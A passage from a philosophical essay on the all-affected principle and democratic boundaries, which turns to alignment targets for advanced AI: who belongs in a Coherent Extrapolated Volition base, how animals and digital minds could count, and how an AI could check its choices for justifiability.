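The other arrangement is Mathias Koenig-Archibugi's proposal that outsiders elect delegates to a legislature whose decisions affect them. If the delegates could speak but not vote, this would be a stronger kind of hearing. Legislators would have to face them regularly, and outsiders could dismiss a delegate who served them badly, which people represented by a trustee cannot do. If the delegates could vote, ten of them voting together could reverse a decision only when the other members split by fewer than ten votes.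 They would have this power over the school curriculum as well as over reactors, unless someone decided which bills affected outsiders enough for their delegates to vote. That would mean solving a small boundary problem for every bill.

The Danes got the closure they wanted at Barsebäck without either arrangement. Danish governments pressed for it for years, and Sweden shut the nuclear plant's two reactors in 1999 and 2005. It is hard to say how much the pressure contributed, since many Swedes also wanted to give up nuclear power and had voted in 1980 to phase it out. Even if it helped, Denmark was a close neighbour whose goodwill Sweden needed, and few affected outsiders have that advantage.

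### From receiving a justification to helping to make it

All this treats the vote as one way among others of getting outsiders' interests taken seriously. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that, for a democrat, taking part is a condition of justification itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state may coerce people only if it can justify doing so to them as free and equal persons.
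2. On a democratic view, it is not enough that a good justification exists. The people whom the state coerces must be able to take part in producing it, through institutions that give them a real say.
3. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, since guards may turn them back by force.
4. So foreigners must be able to take part in deciding how a border is controlled, and no state may settle the matter alone.

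If this is right, the duty of justification becomes a right to participate, at least where a state uses force. David Miller disputes the third step. He thinks a border guard who prevents a person from doing one particular thing, but leaves her free to do many others, does not coerce her. Even if Abizadeh is right about borders, his argument does not extend to most of the cases that made the all-affected principle attractive. Sweden exposed the people of Copenhagen to a risk without giving them orders or threatening them, so their complaint is not about coercion.

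The second step matters more for the justificatory reading. Someone who holds that reading can accept part of that step, because a person who comments on a proposal and gets an answer has taken part in justifying it. Abizadeh would think this too little, and he has a point. When the minister alone decides which reasons are good enough, one party to the dispute is also its judge. The obvious remedy is an independent judge, but a vote does not provide one, because the majority in a referendum also judges its own case and doesn't have to give reasons.

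### Mill and virtual representation

John Stuart Mill made a more practical argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). When a group has no vote, he wrote, its interest is "always in danger of being overlooked", and people in power who do consider it see it differently from the people it concerns. He thought Members of Parliament were often willing to make sacrifices for working people, but hardly any ever looked at a question as a working man would. On strikes, for example, he thought nearly all the leading members took it for granted that the employers were right.

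People who wanted to withhold the vote had long answered this by saying that somebody else already looked after the excluded, which they called *virtual representation*. In 1765 Thomas Whately, a British Treasury official who had helped draft the Stamp Act, defended taxing the American colonists by arguing that most people in Britain had no vote either, and that Parliament represented them all. Mill's father, James Mill, argued in 1820 that women could do without the vote because their fathers or husbands shared their interests.

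Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, answered the defenders of the Stamp Act in the same year. A Briton without a vote paid much the same taxes as his neighbour who had one, so British voters could not burden him without burdening themselves. A tax on Americans, by contrast, spared British voters. Dulany's reply suggests that we can trust people to look after others who have no vote when the two groups gain and lose together. Outsiders often do not share voters' gains and losses in this way. A Swedish minister who wants a safe reactor for her voters will also protect the Danes, but siting it nearer the coast may shift some of the risk from her voters to people who cannot vote against her.

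Even Edmund Burke, who thought virtual representation sometimes better than the actual kind, wrote in 1792 that it could not last without some basis in actual representation. He was arguing that Irish Catholics should have the vote.

A duty of justification requires more of those in power than virtual representation does, though the two can sound alike. James Mill could claim that husbands spoke for their wives without consulting any women. A government with a duty of justification must be able to defend its decision to the people it affects, and under the Aarhus rules it must also notify them and let them challenge the decision in court. Still, the history of virtual representation is a good reason to distrust anyone who has a vote and says that a hearing is enough for other people.

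There is also evidence that governments treat people better once they can vote, even when they are a minority. In *Valuing the Vote*, Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington (2014) found that after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests for voters in the American South, state funds shifted towards counties with a larger share of Black residents. But those voters would take part in repeated elections, so politicians had a lasting reason to court them. A single vote on one reactor would not give the Danes that kind of influence.

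Some people object to exclusion even when it does not harm their interests. Niko Kolodny has questioned whether such exclusion insults them, since a ruler may exclude people because he believes this serves their interests better, as defenders of colonialism claimed. Howard, in *The labors of justice*, replies that the insult concerns people's duties. Every moral agent, Howard argues, has a duty to help bring about just institutions, so making laws is work that belongs to them all, and those who exclude someone tell her that it is none of her business.

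Howard applies this to people who share a polity. Telling a Dane that Swedish school policy is none of her business does not insult her, because it is largely true. Saying the same about the reactor would be false, but an authority that sends her the documents and answers her objections has already accepted that the reactor is her business. Howard also allows a society to let experts such as central bankers make decisions when this serves justice better. His argument therefore supports a presumption in favour of votes for citizens much more than for outsiders.

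### Power over other people

Later in the same book, Mill also replied to those who claim a vote as a right. He wrote that voting is power over others, that nobody can have a moral right to such power, and that voters therefore hold it in trust.

Suppose the Danes had been given votes on the Barsebäck nuclear plant and had used them to close it at once. Swedes would have paid more for electricity and some would have lost their jobs, while the Danes would have gained safety without sharing those losses. A hearing would have taken only some of the Swedes' time. So it is reasonable to require a stronger justification for a vote than for a hearing. But this doesn't justify leaving all the votes with the Swedes, because those votes gave them power over the Danes, and they got the electricity while the Danes bore part of the risk.

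Saunders would limit a group's power over outsiders instead of sharing it with them. He argues in *Defining the demos* that any group may run its own affairs but may not harm outsiders, much as an individual may not injure other people. He makes an exception for unavoidable injuries, where democracy may require a wider franchise. That exception could be large, since every reactor imposes some risk and the waste plant must harm one valley or the other. A strict ban on harming outsiders would forbid much of what modern states do. Under a looser ban, somebody must decide how much harm is too much, and in the Hinkley case the British government decided that itself.

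His other argument, that only agents can vote, rules out babies and foxes but is no reason to refuse a vote to an adult in Copenhagen.

A more radical reply is that being affected does not entitle anyone to take part. In *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021) consider five reasons why it might: that taking part protects people's interests, lets them govern themselves, increases welfare, puts them in equal relations with others, or is only fair. They conclude that all five fail, and suggest withholding belief in the principle or looking for a better reason. Protecting interests seems a weak reason, since an enforceable ban on fallout would protect the Mexicans in the nuclear test case better than a vote would.

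This conclusion threatens the justificatory reading too, because a hearing is also a way of taking part. But its defenders can base the case for hearings on the decision-maker's duty to take affected people's interests into account, since officials who do not ask people about their interests will often get them wrong. They need not claim that affected people have a basic right to be heard.

### Weighted votes, budgets and strikes

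Several theorists have looked for something between a hearing and an equal vote. Angell and Huseby propose weighting votes by how much a decision affects each voter. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one, and nobody gets what they care about most. If a person with a large stake gets 5 votes and a person with a small stake gets 1, all three pass by 5 to 2.

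Angell and Huseby justify weighted votes by appeal to autonomy. They think people should be authors of their own lives, and co-authors of decisions that have to be collective, to the extent that those decisions affect their lives. They therefore reject a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone in the world the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and acquire the same interest in Australian border rules. Since France is the more powerful country, Albert already has more power over the world, so equalizing the totals would give him less say in Australia than Brita. That seems unfair when the rules matter equally to both.

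They also reject a scheme from Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that gives extra weight to people who are worse off than justice requires. Those people might vote for policies that make the injustice worse, and the scheme builds in one theory of justice when citizens are supposed to settle such questions together.

Weighted votes would resolve some of the awkward cases about outsiders. The owner of the Mediterranean beach bar would get a tiny vote on the British budget, and people in Copenhagen would get a substantial one on Barsebäck. But in the example of the three proposals, the person with 5 votes wins whatever the other two do. They can only ask her to consider their interests and explain herself, which the duty of justification would require anyway. So even perfectly weighted votes would not make that duty unnecessary.

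Zimmermann (2017), in *Economic Participation Rights and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that people need both. In her view, affected people who cannot take part have no means of making decision-makers consider their interests, which leaves them vulnerable even if nobody is currently harming them. Excluding them also denies their equal status and deprives decision-makers of information that would improve their deliberations. She applies this argument to people whom a state coerces, dominates or exploits, and to those who cooperate with it, for example under a trade agreement.

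The right to take part can take forms other than voting in elections. Zimmermann's examples include participatory budgeting, in which residents meet to discuss local needs and choose representatives to allocate public money. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in the late 1980s, and by 2012 about 1,500 cities had adopted it. She suggests that towns on either side of a national border could run a joint budget for protecting their environment.

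Strikes are another example. The Finnish company Viking Line wanted to reflag a ship that sailed between Finland and Estonia as Estonian so that it could pay Estonian wages. The workers' unions planned to strike. The company won at the European Court of Justice, but the ruling set off a public debate about the right to strike across borders. However, strikes and boycotts only work for people who have something to withhold, such as the labor a shipping company needs from its sailors. People who live downwind of a nuclear reactor can't stop it by refusing to cooperate.

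Zimmermann also thinks that people who use such rights must not knowingly use them in unjust or exploitative ways, and must be able to justify their choices publicly to the others affected. A striker doesn't have to write to everyone whose ferry is late, but anyone whose important interests suffer can challenge her to explain. Owen offers outsiders a justification instead of a vote, while Zimmermann gives them a share of power and requires them to justify how they use it. That duty would apply to the Danes who voted to close Barsebäck, and it partly answers the worry about giving them power over Swedes.

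### Hearings that someone can enforce

Zimmermann's point about vulnerability fits the Germans' position over Hinkley, because they had no effective way to make the British government notify them in time. Votes in British elections might have helped, but would also have given Germans power over unrelated matters such as British schools and hospitals. A narrower remedy would be an independent international body that could decide whether a state owes its neighbours notice, and halt the project until the state has given it. Aarhus partly meets this need by requiring effective remedies, including injunctions where appropriate. But the accused state's own courts usually grant these, and in this case the English courts accepted the government's assessment of the risk. The Espoo committee disagreed with that assessment but could only make recommendations.

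Such a body would give outsiders the power to delay a decision without a share in making it. That would do a lot to stop governments from overlooking them. It would do less about Mill's other fear, because a minister who has heard everyone may still count a foreigner's illness for less than a voter's job, and find reasons that satisfy a court. In most cross-border disputes this is probably tolerable, since the harm is modest or the neighbours will soon need each other's help. It is much harder to accept in the case of Tuvalu, whose people could lose their country to emissions from states that have little need of their goodwill. But an equal vote in a global electorate would give Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people almost no influence. A veto or an enforceable right to compensation would protect them better.

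## Whose values an AI extrapolates and whose interests it must respect

Tuvalu's people can at least protest, and the states whose emissions threaten them can still emit less. An AI far more capable than any government might be impossible to correct once it is running, so its builders would have to decide beforehand whose wishes should guide it and what it would owe everyone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The wishes of billions of people would then guide it, instead of those of a handful of programmers. But animals, people not yet born and any conscious minds running on computers would have no say in its goals, although it could affect all of them.

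### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's *volition*, as opposed to his decision. An AI would find it by modeling Fred's mind and predicting what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Sometimes Fred needs more than facts. Suppose he decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes he is doing it to stop Steve from hurting people. Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI that took this hope into account would predict that the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by the murder, and it would not count the murder as something Fred wants.

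Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the AI predicts what we would all want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, had spent longer growing up together and "were more the people we wished we were". It acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Strong, clear opposition from 10 percent of humanity may outweigh a mild, confused preference held by 60 percent, so this is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement to steer humanity into a particular future than to steer it away from one, although he was already unsure whether these rules belonged in the AI's starting code.

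Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list in 2004 that the collective volition makes the decisions about the AI's code, so it is not something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy. Extrapolated humanity could rewrite that code, replace the AI with something else or shut it down. A place in the *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates, is therefore a share in power, much like membership of a demos.

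### Why the base is living humans

Yudkowsky thinks the programmers of such an AI are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building the AI and feared getting it wrong. Neither side could persuade the other to extrapolate only the values of its own group, whether Americans or Muslims, but both could accept extrapolating everyone's. He hopes that including everyone will also give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

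Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that this argument rests on what is in effect the all-affected principle, read as a rule of membership. That reading seems to call for a larger base than living humans. Yudkowsky answers that we should begin with the people alive today and let their extrapolated volition decide whether to admit chimpanzees in the next round. He still lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that our wiser selves might come to see as a crime.

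A later defence of the living-human base appears in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. It gives three arguments against including other mammals:

- We could be wrong that animals matter morally, and putting them in the base might make the error permanent. If they do matter, extrapolated humans will realize this and protect them.
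- Extrapolated animals might want very strange things, such as a world where they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.
- People who care about animals can spend some of their own influence on protecting them. It would be unfair to everybody else if the programmers settled the matter in their favour from the start.

Arbital concedes that the first two arguments would equally support a base containing only the people who built the AI. So the case for a wider base rests mostly on the argument about fairness between humans. Animals are not sponsoring the project and will not get angry if it leaves them out, and the dead physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". These may be good political reasons, but they depend on who can make trouble. Small children and uncontacted tribes cannot make trouble either. Arbital includes them partly because ignoring powerless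 people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead, and partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, which is also true of many animals.

A commenter on the page doubts that living humans are the obvious group to include. One person might propose weighting people by their current influence, another might want to include every human who has ever lived, and a third might want to include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. The commenter adds that equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so proposing them is a poor way to win those people's cooperation.

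In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that an AI could start by extrapolating the values of the adults alive when it is built and let them decide whether to add anyone to this base. The AI might still look after a being left out of the base, because the members may want it to. But Bostrom sees a danger in acting only where people broadly agree, because an ungenerous minority could then block protection for animals or digital minds.

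Arbital draws the opposite lesson from the same feature of CEV: most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with such an AI, so a small number who strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Which minority gets its way seems to depend on what happens if the AI does nothing. Those who object can stop the AI from acting to harm animals, but if people are already harming them and the AI would have to step in, the minority opposed to protecting animals can stop it from doing so.

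### The case for a larger base

Baum calls the question of whom to include the question of *standing*, and compares it to the boundary problem in democracy. He gives the example of self-driving cars that learn to drive from their passengers' preferences. Passengers like to arrive quickly, while almost everybody else, including the people who breathe the air outside, would benefit from slower driving that uses less energy. These other people have no standing if the cars learn only from passengers. According to a study Baum cites, a car's programming can change its energy use per mile by 13 percent.

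Programmers cannot leave the AI to work out who has standing, because any procedure it uses must already include some people and not others. American women, for example, got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum worries most about future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. He thinks children have parents to look after their interests, but people tend to care less about distant generations.

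In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), the philosopher Adrià Moret proposes a base that would contain every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. Moret asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolates the values of only the head of the company that built it, or of only men. Nobody would accept a base of only men if a base of all humans were available, because men might not come to care about women as much as themselves, even with enough time to reflect. Moret thinks that animals are in a worse position than women would be, since humans already inflict enormous suffering on animals in factory farms for the sake of taste.

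Digital minds might be at even greater risk. They could be easy to copy, and they might struggle to convince anyone that they suffer. An AI could create them by accident if some of its internal programs worked better when they could feel pain. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient among those whose values the AI extrapolates, and he appeals directly to the all-affected principle to support this.

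This brings back decision-dependence, because the AI's choices will determine which future beings exist. Moret warns that an AI trying to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted could create huge numbers of minds that were very easy to please and then please them. He therefore has the AI answer at each moment only to the beings that exist then, with new beings joining the base when they come into existence. This removes the circularity, since we can list the beings that exist now without knowing what the AI will do next.

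It leaves two problems that Moret does not fully answer. One is that a majority could create its own allies. If 60 percent of the base wanted something badly enough, they could have the AI create billions of minds that agreed with them, and the other 40 percent would soon have almost no influence. Moret expects the extrapolated members to foresee the effects of creating new minds, but a majority that stands to gain might foresee them and go ahead anyway. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of later work there by Baum, describes a similar danger among humans, who could change society's aggregate values through fertility policy or even genocide.

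Victims also join the base too late. Moret accepts that humans might still want to run simulations full of suffering minds, and relies on those minds to outvote the humans once the minds exist, when the suffering has already started. A duty of justification could apply earlier, because the AI can foresee that these minds would ask why anyone had created them to suffer, and that it would have no good answer.

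Moret himself doubts that anyone should build his version in practice. Its opponents might react so strongly that animals end up worse off. An AI meant to value digital minds might also create vast numbers of them without detecting their misery if its measure of suffering were flawed.

### Three ways for an outsider to count

Moret argues that all sentient beings "have claims in favour of having their interests taken into account", and that human concern cannot be relied on to meet those claims. He concludes that they belong in the base. Owen's criticism of the membership reading applies here too, because having interests that must count is different from having a share in the decision. There are at least three ways in which an AI might take account of a being's interests:

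- The being belongs to the base, so what it would want helps to set the AI's goals.
- The being is outside the base, but the members' extrapolated volition includes some concern for it.
- The AI must be able to justify what it does in terms of the being's interests, whatever the base wants.

Yudkowsky, Baum and Moret do not compare all three, so the comparison here is this report's own. Bostrom comes closest to the last arrangement. He considers an AI that would pick, from the morally permissible actions, the one that humanity's CEV prefers. Requiring the AI's actions to be justifiable has the same structure but is less demanding, because the AI would need to know only whether it could defend an action to those it affects, not everything that morality permits.

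Suppose the base consists of all living humans, and the AI must choose between two ways of generating electricity. Plan P dams a river and floods a valley full of animals. Plan Q leaves the valley alone but produces less electricity.

| | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in the base | +10 | +8 |
| Animals in the valley | −6 | 0 |

If the animals are outside the base, what happens to them depends on how much the humans care about them. Let w be the weight that extrapolated humans give to an animal's loss compared with an equal loss of their own. They value P at 10 − 6w and Q at 8, so they choose P whenever w is below 1/3. At a weight of 0.3, which is much more concern than most farmed animals get now, P still scores higher, at 8.2 to 8, and an AI that faithfully followed the base would flood the valley. Extrapolation might raise w well above 1/3, since most people already think cruelty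 is wrong and might extend this to every being that can suffer, but factory farming gives some reason to doubt it.

Now suppose the animals are in the base and, for simplicity, that each side cares only about itself and the AI weights each side's gains and losses by its share of influence. The AI chooses Q if the animals have more than a quarter of the influence. Animals greatly outnumber people, so with equal influence per head they might have nine-tenths of it. The AI would then choose Q even if the animals lost only 1 from the dam. It would value P at 0.1 and Q at 0.8, so the humans would have to give up 2 to spare the animals a loss of 1. Membership in the base can therefore protect outsiders too little or too much, depending on how many of them there are.

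To meet the requirement of justifiability, the AI must compare what the animals would lose under P, which is 6, with what the humans would give up under Q, which is 2. Since w does not appear in this comparison, the AI must reject P however little the humans care. This doesn't give the animals a veto. If they would lose only 1 from the dam, the AI could justify it by pointing to the 2 that the humans would otherwise forgo.

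The result depends on which test of justifiability the AI uses. If 60 animals would lose 0.1 each and one human would forgo the whole 2, adding up the losses would still favour Q, but comparing them one by one would favour the dam. The requirement excludes P at every value of w only after its designers have settled how to compare losses.

Whether the AI must reject P also depends on whether the animals can feel anything. Suppose the valley contains only insects, which are sentient with probability p. Their expected loss is 6p, so the AI must reject P only if p is above 1/3. This is the same threshold as for w, but p is an estimate of a fact rather than a measure of concern. People who want the electricity have a motive to doubt that insects suffer, so the AI would have to base its estimate on evidence about insects, not on what the base would like to be true.

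*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes *moral aggregation*, which combines values or moral considerations, from *social aggregation*, which tries to deal with disagreement between people. (Kevin Baum is not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing.) CEV is mainly a method of social aggregation, while the comparison of 6 with 2 is moral aggregation. An AI could use both, drawing its goals from the base and checking each plan against the interests of everyone it affects.

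### How much the requirement leaves for the base to decide

The check could easily end up determining the whole decision. Suppose a third plan, R, gives the humans 7 and improves the valley so that the animals gain 3. If the AI must justify every choice to everyone by comparing all gains and losses, it must also reject Q, because the animals would miss out on 3 so that the humans could have 1 more. What the humans want would then matter only in a tie. Bostrom saw a similar difficulty with telling an AI to do whatever is morally best, because it might sacrifice humanity for some greater good.

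A narrower requirement would apply only to losses. The AI would have to reject P, but the base could choose between Q and R, and would choose Q if w was below 1/3. The base's volition would still affect the outcome, but outsiders would have no claim to share in the benefits of the most powerful technology ever built, a conclusion Moret would surely reject.

The narrower requirement also needs a baseline. Flooding the valley is a loss compared with leaving it alone. But if people had polluted the river for a century, would leaving the pollution there count as a loss to the animals, or only as a failure to help them? Whoever chooses the baseline can exclude claims, just as a waste authority can by choosing its own list of sites.

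Even members of the base may need a requirement of justifiability to protect them. Bostrom suggested handling moral uncertainty by having competing views bargain like parties in a parliament. Arbital applies the idea to CEV, and a note from 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with a serious objection to one version. Suppose that if the members cannot agree, the AI picks one at random to be dictator. Suppose also that one member in a hundred wants to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. The 1% risk of hell then cancels the expected benefit of a random choice, so the others would concede almost anything to avoid it. In the note, Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out using a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. A requirement of justifiability would rule out hell directly, because the person who wants it could never justify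 it to the people inside.

### Extrapolating someone to find out what is good for them

The requirement may seem to bring outsiders into the base after all, because the AI may have to extrapolate their values in order to respect their interests. To compare losses, it has to know what outsiders such as the animals stand to lose, and the example of Fred's boxes shows that this can depend on what they would want if they knew more.

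An AI can extrapolate what someone would want either to find out how a decision would affect them or to let their wishes help set the AI's goals. Doctors do the first when they ask an unconscious patient's family what treatment she would have chosen. Her imagined answer is good evidence about how to treat her, but it gives her no share in deciding the hospital's budget. Yudkowsky describes the second when he writes that the collective volition makes the decisions about the AI's own code.

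An AI may extrapolate people because they belong to the base or only to learn what they stand to lose, and the difference affects how it treats their wishes about other people's lives. Suppose some outsiders, once extrapolated, would like everyone in the base to adopt their religion. If they belonged to the base, this wish would have some influence on the AI's goals. Since they don't, the AI can set it aside, except to the extent that other people's unbelief really makes their own lives worse. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a wish like this reflects a real loss, as it was for the person offended by a gay couple's marriage.

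An AI's predictions of what otters would choose are also replaceable as evidence of how the dam would affect them. If physiologists could measure an otter's distress directly, the AI could use those measurements instead. But if otters belonged to the base, the AI could not replace their volitions with measurements of distress, because it would then be deciding for them.

Using extrapolation only as evidence partly answers Arbital's worry about the strange preferences of extrapolated animals. Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so that extrapolation is short. To learn whether otters would mind moving to another river, the AI might predict which river they would stay in after trying both, which is also a short extrapolation. It need not predict what an otter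 with superhuman intelligence would think about electricity, since that otter would be a different creature. Yudkowsky warns people who want to help a friend not to extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily accept, though he thinks an AI may go further.

Extrapolation can also be poor evidence of someone's interests. Yudkowsky suspects that a six-month-old baby's volition, extrapolated without regard to anyone else's, might not lead to a human adult, because a baby's mind contains no plan to grow up. Most of us think that growing up is in the baby's interests. If we are right, her interests and her extrapolated volition can differ, and the AI needs another way to learn what is good for her.

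The distinction between whose values an AI extrapolates and whose interests it must respect holds even if, as some people believe, a person's interests simply are whatever they would want under ideal conditions. On that view, extrapolating a person's wishes defines what they stand to lose, rather than only giving evidence of it. The AI would have to use the outsider's extrapolated wishes to work out the figure of 6, but it could still draw its goals from someone else.

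A harder case is an outsider who wants, above all, a place in the base. The AI might find that exclusion is itself a serious loss to her, as a southerner might mind a waste plant more if northerners had imposed it. It would then have to weigh that loss against what the members would lose by admitting her. Sometimes the requirement would support admitting her. This is unlikely for otters, which don't know the base exists, but more likely for digital minds that understand what they are excluded from.

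Extrapolating anyone too closely also poses a practical danger, because a sufficiently detailed model of a suffering mind might itself suffer. Yudkowsky thinks the AI could use cruder models that are not conscious, but worries that these might introduce biases. A crude model may often be good enough for comparing losses, since the AI only needs to determine which loss is larger.

### Who chose the requirement

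Someone has to put the requirement into the AI before it consults the base, and Yudkowsky refused to put in any such requirement. He admitted that CEV could turn out badly. If four-fifths of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the selfish majority would lose nothing by it. A correspondent suggested that some rights should hold whatever the majority thinks. Yudkowsky replied that writing a bill of rights into the starting code would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but could not change anything.

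The obvious reply is that nobody asked the people in the base who should be in it. As Yudkowsky writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Every design begins with some choice that the people it affects did not make, so he cannot reject the requirement merely because someone chose it in advance. But he could still argue that programmers should make as few of these choices as possible, and that having to impose one does not justify imposing a second.

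A better reply is that the base has authority over only some matters. The members of a club can agree to paint their clubhouse green, but even unanimous agreement doesn't entitle them to dump their rubbish in a neighbour's garden, and someone who stops them hasn't taken over the club. Similarly, the humans in the example can agree to accept less electricity or more, because the electricity is theirs, but their agreement doesn't make it acceptable to impose a loss of 6 on someone else for a gain of 2. A requirement that prevents this takes away a power the base had no right to, so the programmers don't need the base's permission to add it.

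One of Yudkowsky's own arguments supports this. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky says he will delete people's names from any advice they give him, so that Dennis can recommend only a general policy. We can delete the word "human" in the same way. Someone who had an equal chance of being on either side in the example would expect 2 from plan P and 4 from plan Q, and would have no reason to want an AI that was free to choose P. Yudkowsky could object that otters do not give advice, but he includes babies, who do not give advice either.

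Arbital also suggests a check that goes further than an off switch. The extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to building the AI would approve or reject what everyone's CEV would do, but could do nothing else. If it rejects the result, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated volitions that would disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the new result is also rejected, the AI shuts down. Arbital defends this partly by arguing that fairness to a selfish majority would be unfair to the artificial people they wanted to hurt, but somebody chose that value without consulting the majority.

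This check would protect outsiders less well than a requirement of justifiability. Outsiders would depend on the contributors' concern for them instead of the majority's, and the contributors' w might also be below 1/3. The contributors are also supposed to reject only outcomes too horrible to allow, which might not include flooding a valley.

These replies justify having some requirement, but not any particular version of it. Baum points out that an AI with built-in ethics raises the same difficulties as one that follows society's views, because its designers must still decide whether to count future generations or the AI itself. To specify this requirement, designers must decide which beings could have interests, how to measure a loss and against what baseline, and whether to add losses up. They could easily make some of these decisions badly, and Yudkowsky's estimate of three mistakes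 in ten may be optimistic.

Letting the base change the requirement later would allow it to correct honest mistakes, but also to delete the requirement altogether. A selfish majority would do so as soon as it wanted something like plan P. The programmers could instead make permanent only the rule that an outsider's loss counts as much as an equal loss to a member, and let the AI keep improving its estimates of who can suffer and how much. That would leave fewer mistakes beyond repair, but the programmers would still have the power to decide which part nobody could change.

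## How an AI could test its choices for justifiability

An AI that must justify its plans to everyone they affect needs a way to check a plan before acting on it. Three recent proposals about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, suggest what this check could involve.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, object to two popular approaches to AI alignment, that an AI should follow people's intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect. They would align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that an AI should satisfy as many human preferences as it can. They want each system to follow standards that suit its job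 and pass Scanlon's test, meaning that nobody with a stake could reasonably reject them. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, ask how an AI with limited time and computing power could work out what the people affected would agree to.

None of these proposals lays down a complete test for a single decision, but together they suggest a procedure along these lines:

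1. List the options.
2. Find out who has a stake in the choice.
3. Estimate how much each of them stands to gain or lose.
4. State the strongest objection each could make.
5. Compare the objections.
6. Choose, and record the reasons.
7. Let someone outside the system contest the decision.

Suppose the regional authority asks an AI whether to put the waste plant in the north, where it would impose a burden of 2 units on each of 100 people, or in the south, where it would impose a burden of 5 units on each of 30. The AI has to find out these figures itself.

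### Options, people and stakes

If the authority asks the AI to compare two sites in the south, the AI can notice that a northern site is missing only if it knows what the plant is for and what the authority has the power to build. It should then add the northern site, or at least record that the authority left it out. An AI that acts on its own also has options such as waiting or asking someone first. These are often the easiest to justify, but the AI will leave them out if it lists only ways of finishing its task.

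To find out who has a stake, the AI must predict where the plant's smells, lorries and run-off will go. It also has to look beyond the people who give it instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written for the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes "those whose instructions Claude should give weight to" from "those whose *interests* Claude should give weight to", such as third parties in a conversation. It calls the first group "principals", and Claude should also act on their behalf. They are currently Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users.

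This resembles the difference between having a share in a decision and having one's interests count in it. But giving weight to someone's interests is less than owing them a justification. When Claude negotiates for a user, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. That seems right when the other party can speak for itself. But when an AI chooses a site for a waste authority, the southerners may not know that anyone is choosing.

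Estimating the stakes is hard because what people do and say is an unreliable guide to what they stand to lose. If southerners rarely complain about a smelly farm, the AI might infer that they don't mind the smell, when they have actually given up complaining. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot rule out even absurd explanations, such as that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. The AI therefore has to start with some assumptions about what is good for people. It also has to compare one person's losses with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for doing so, but they accept that some comparisons are easy, such as one person's discomfort in a mask against another's severe illness.

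### Predicting what people would object to

An objection contains more than a number. A southerner might say that the only school in the valley is next to the site, or that the authority promised her parents it would never build there. The best way to learn such things is to ask. When the AI cannot ask, it has to predict what people would say. Levine and colleagues use the term *virtual bargaining* for simulating what each party would bring to a negotiation. Language models can restate a conflict from several perspectives, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out, but these may not be the perspectives of the people concerned.

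Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that transcribes a discussion live and uses a language model to speak for relevant people who are absent. They tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators found that it raised perspectives they had not considered, but that its contributions were sometimes too general. The students could not tell whether the absent people would have made the same points.

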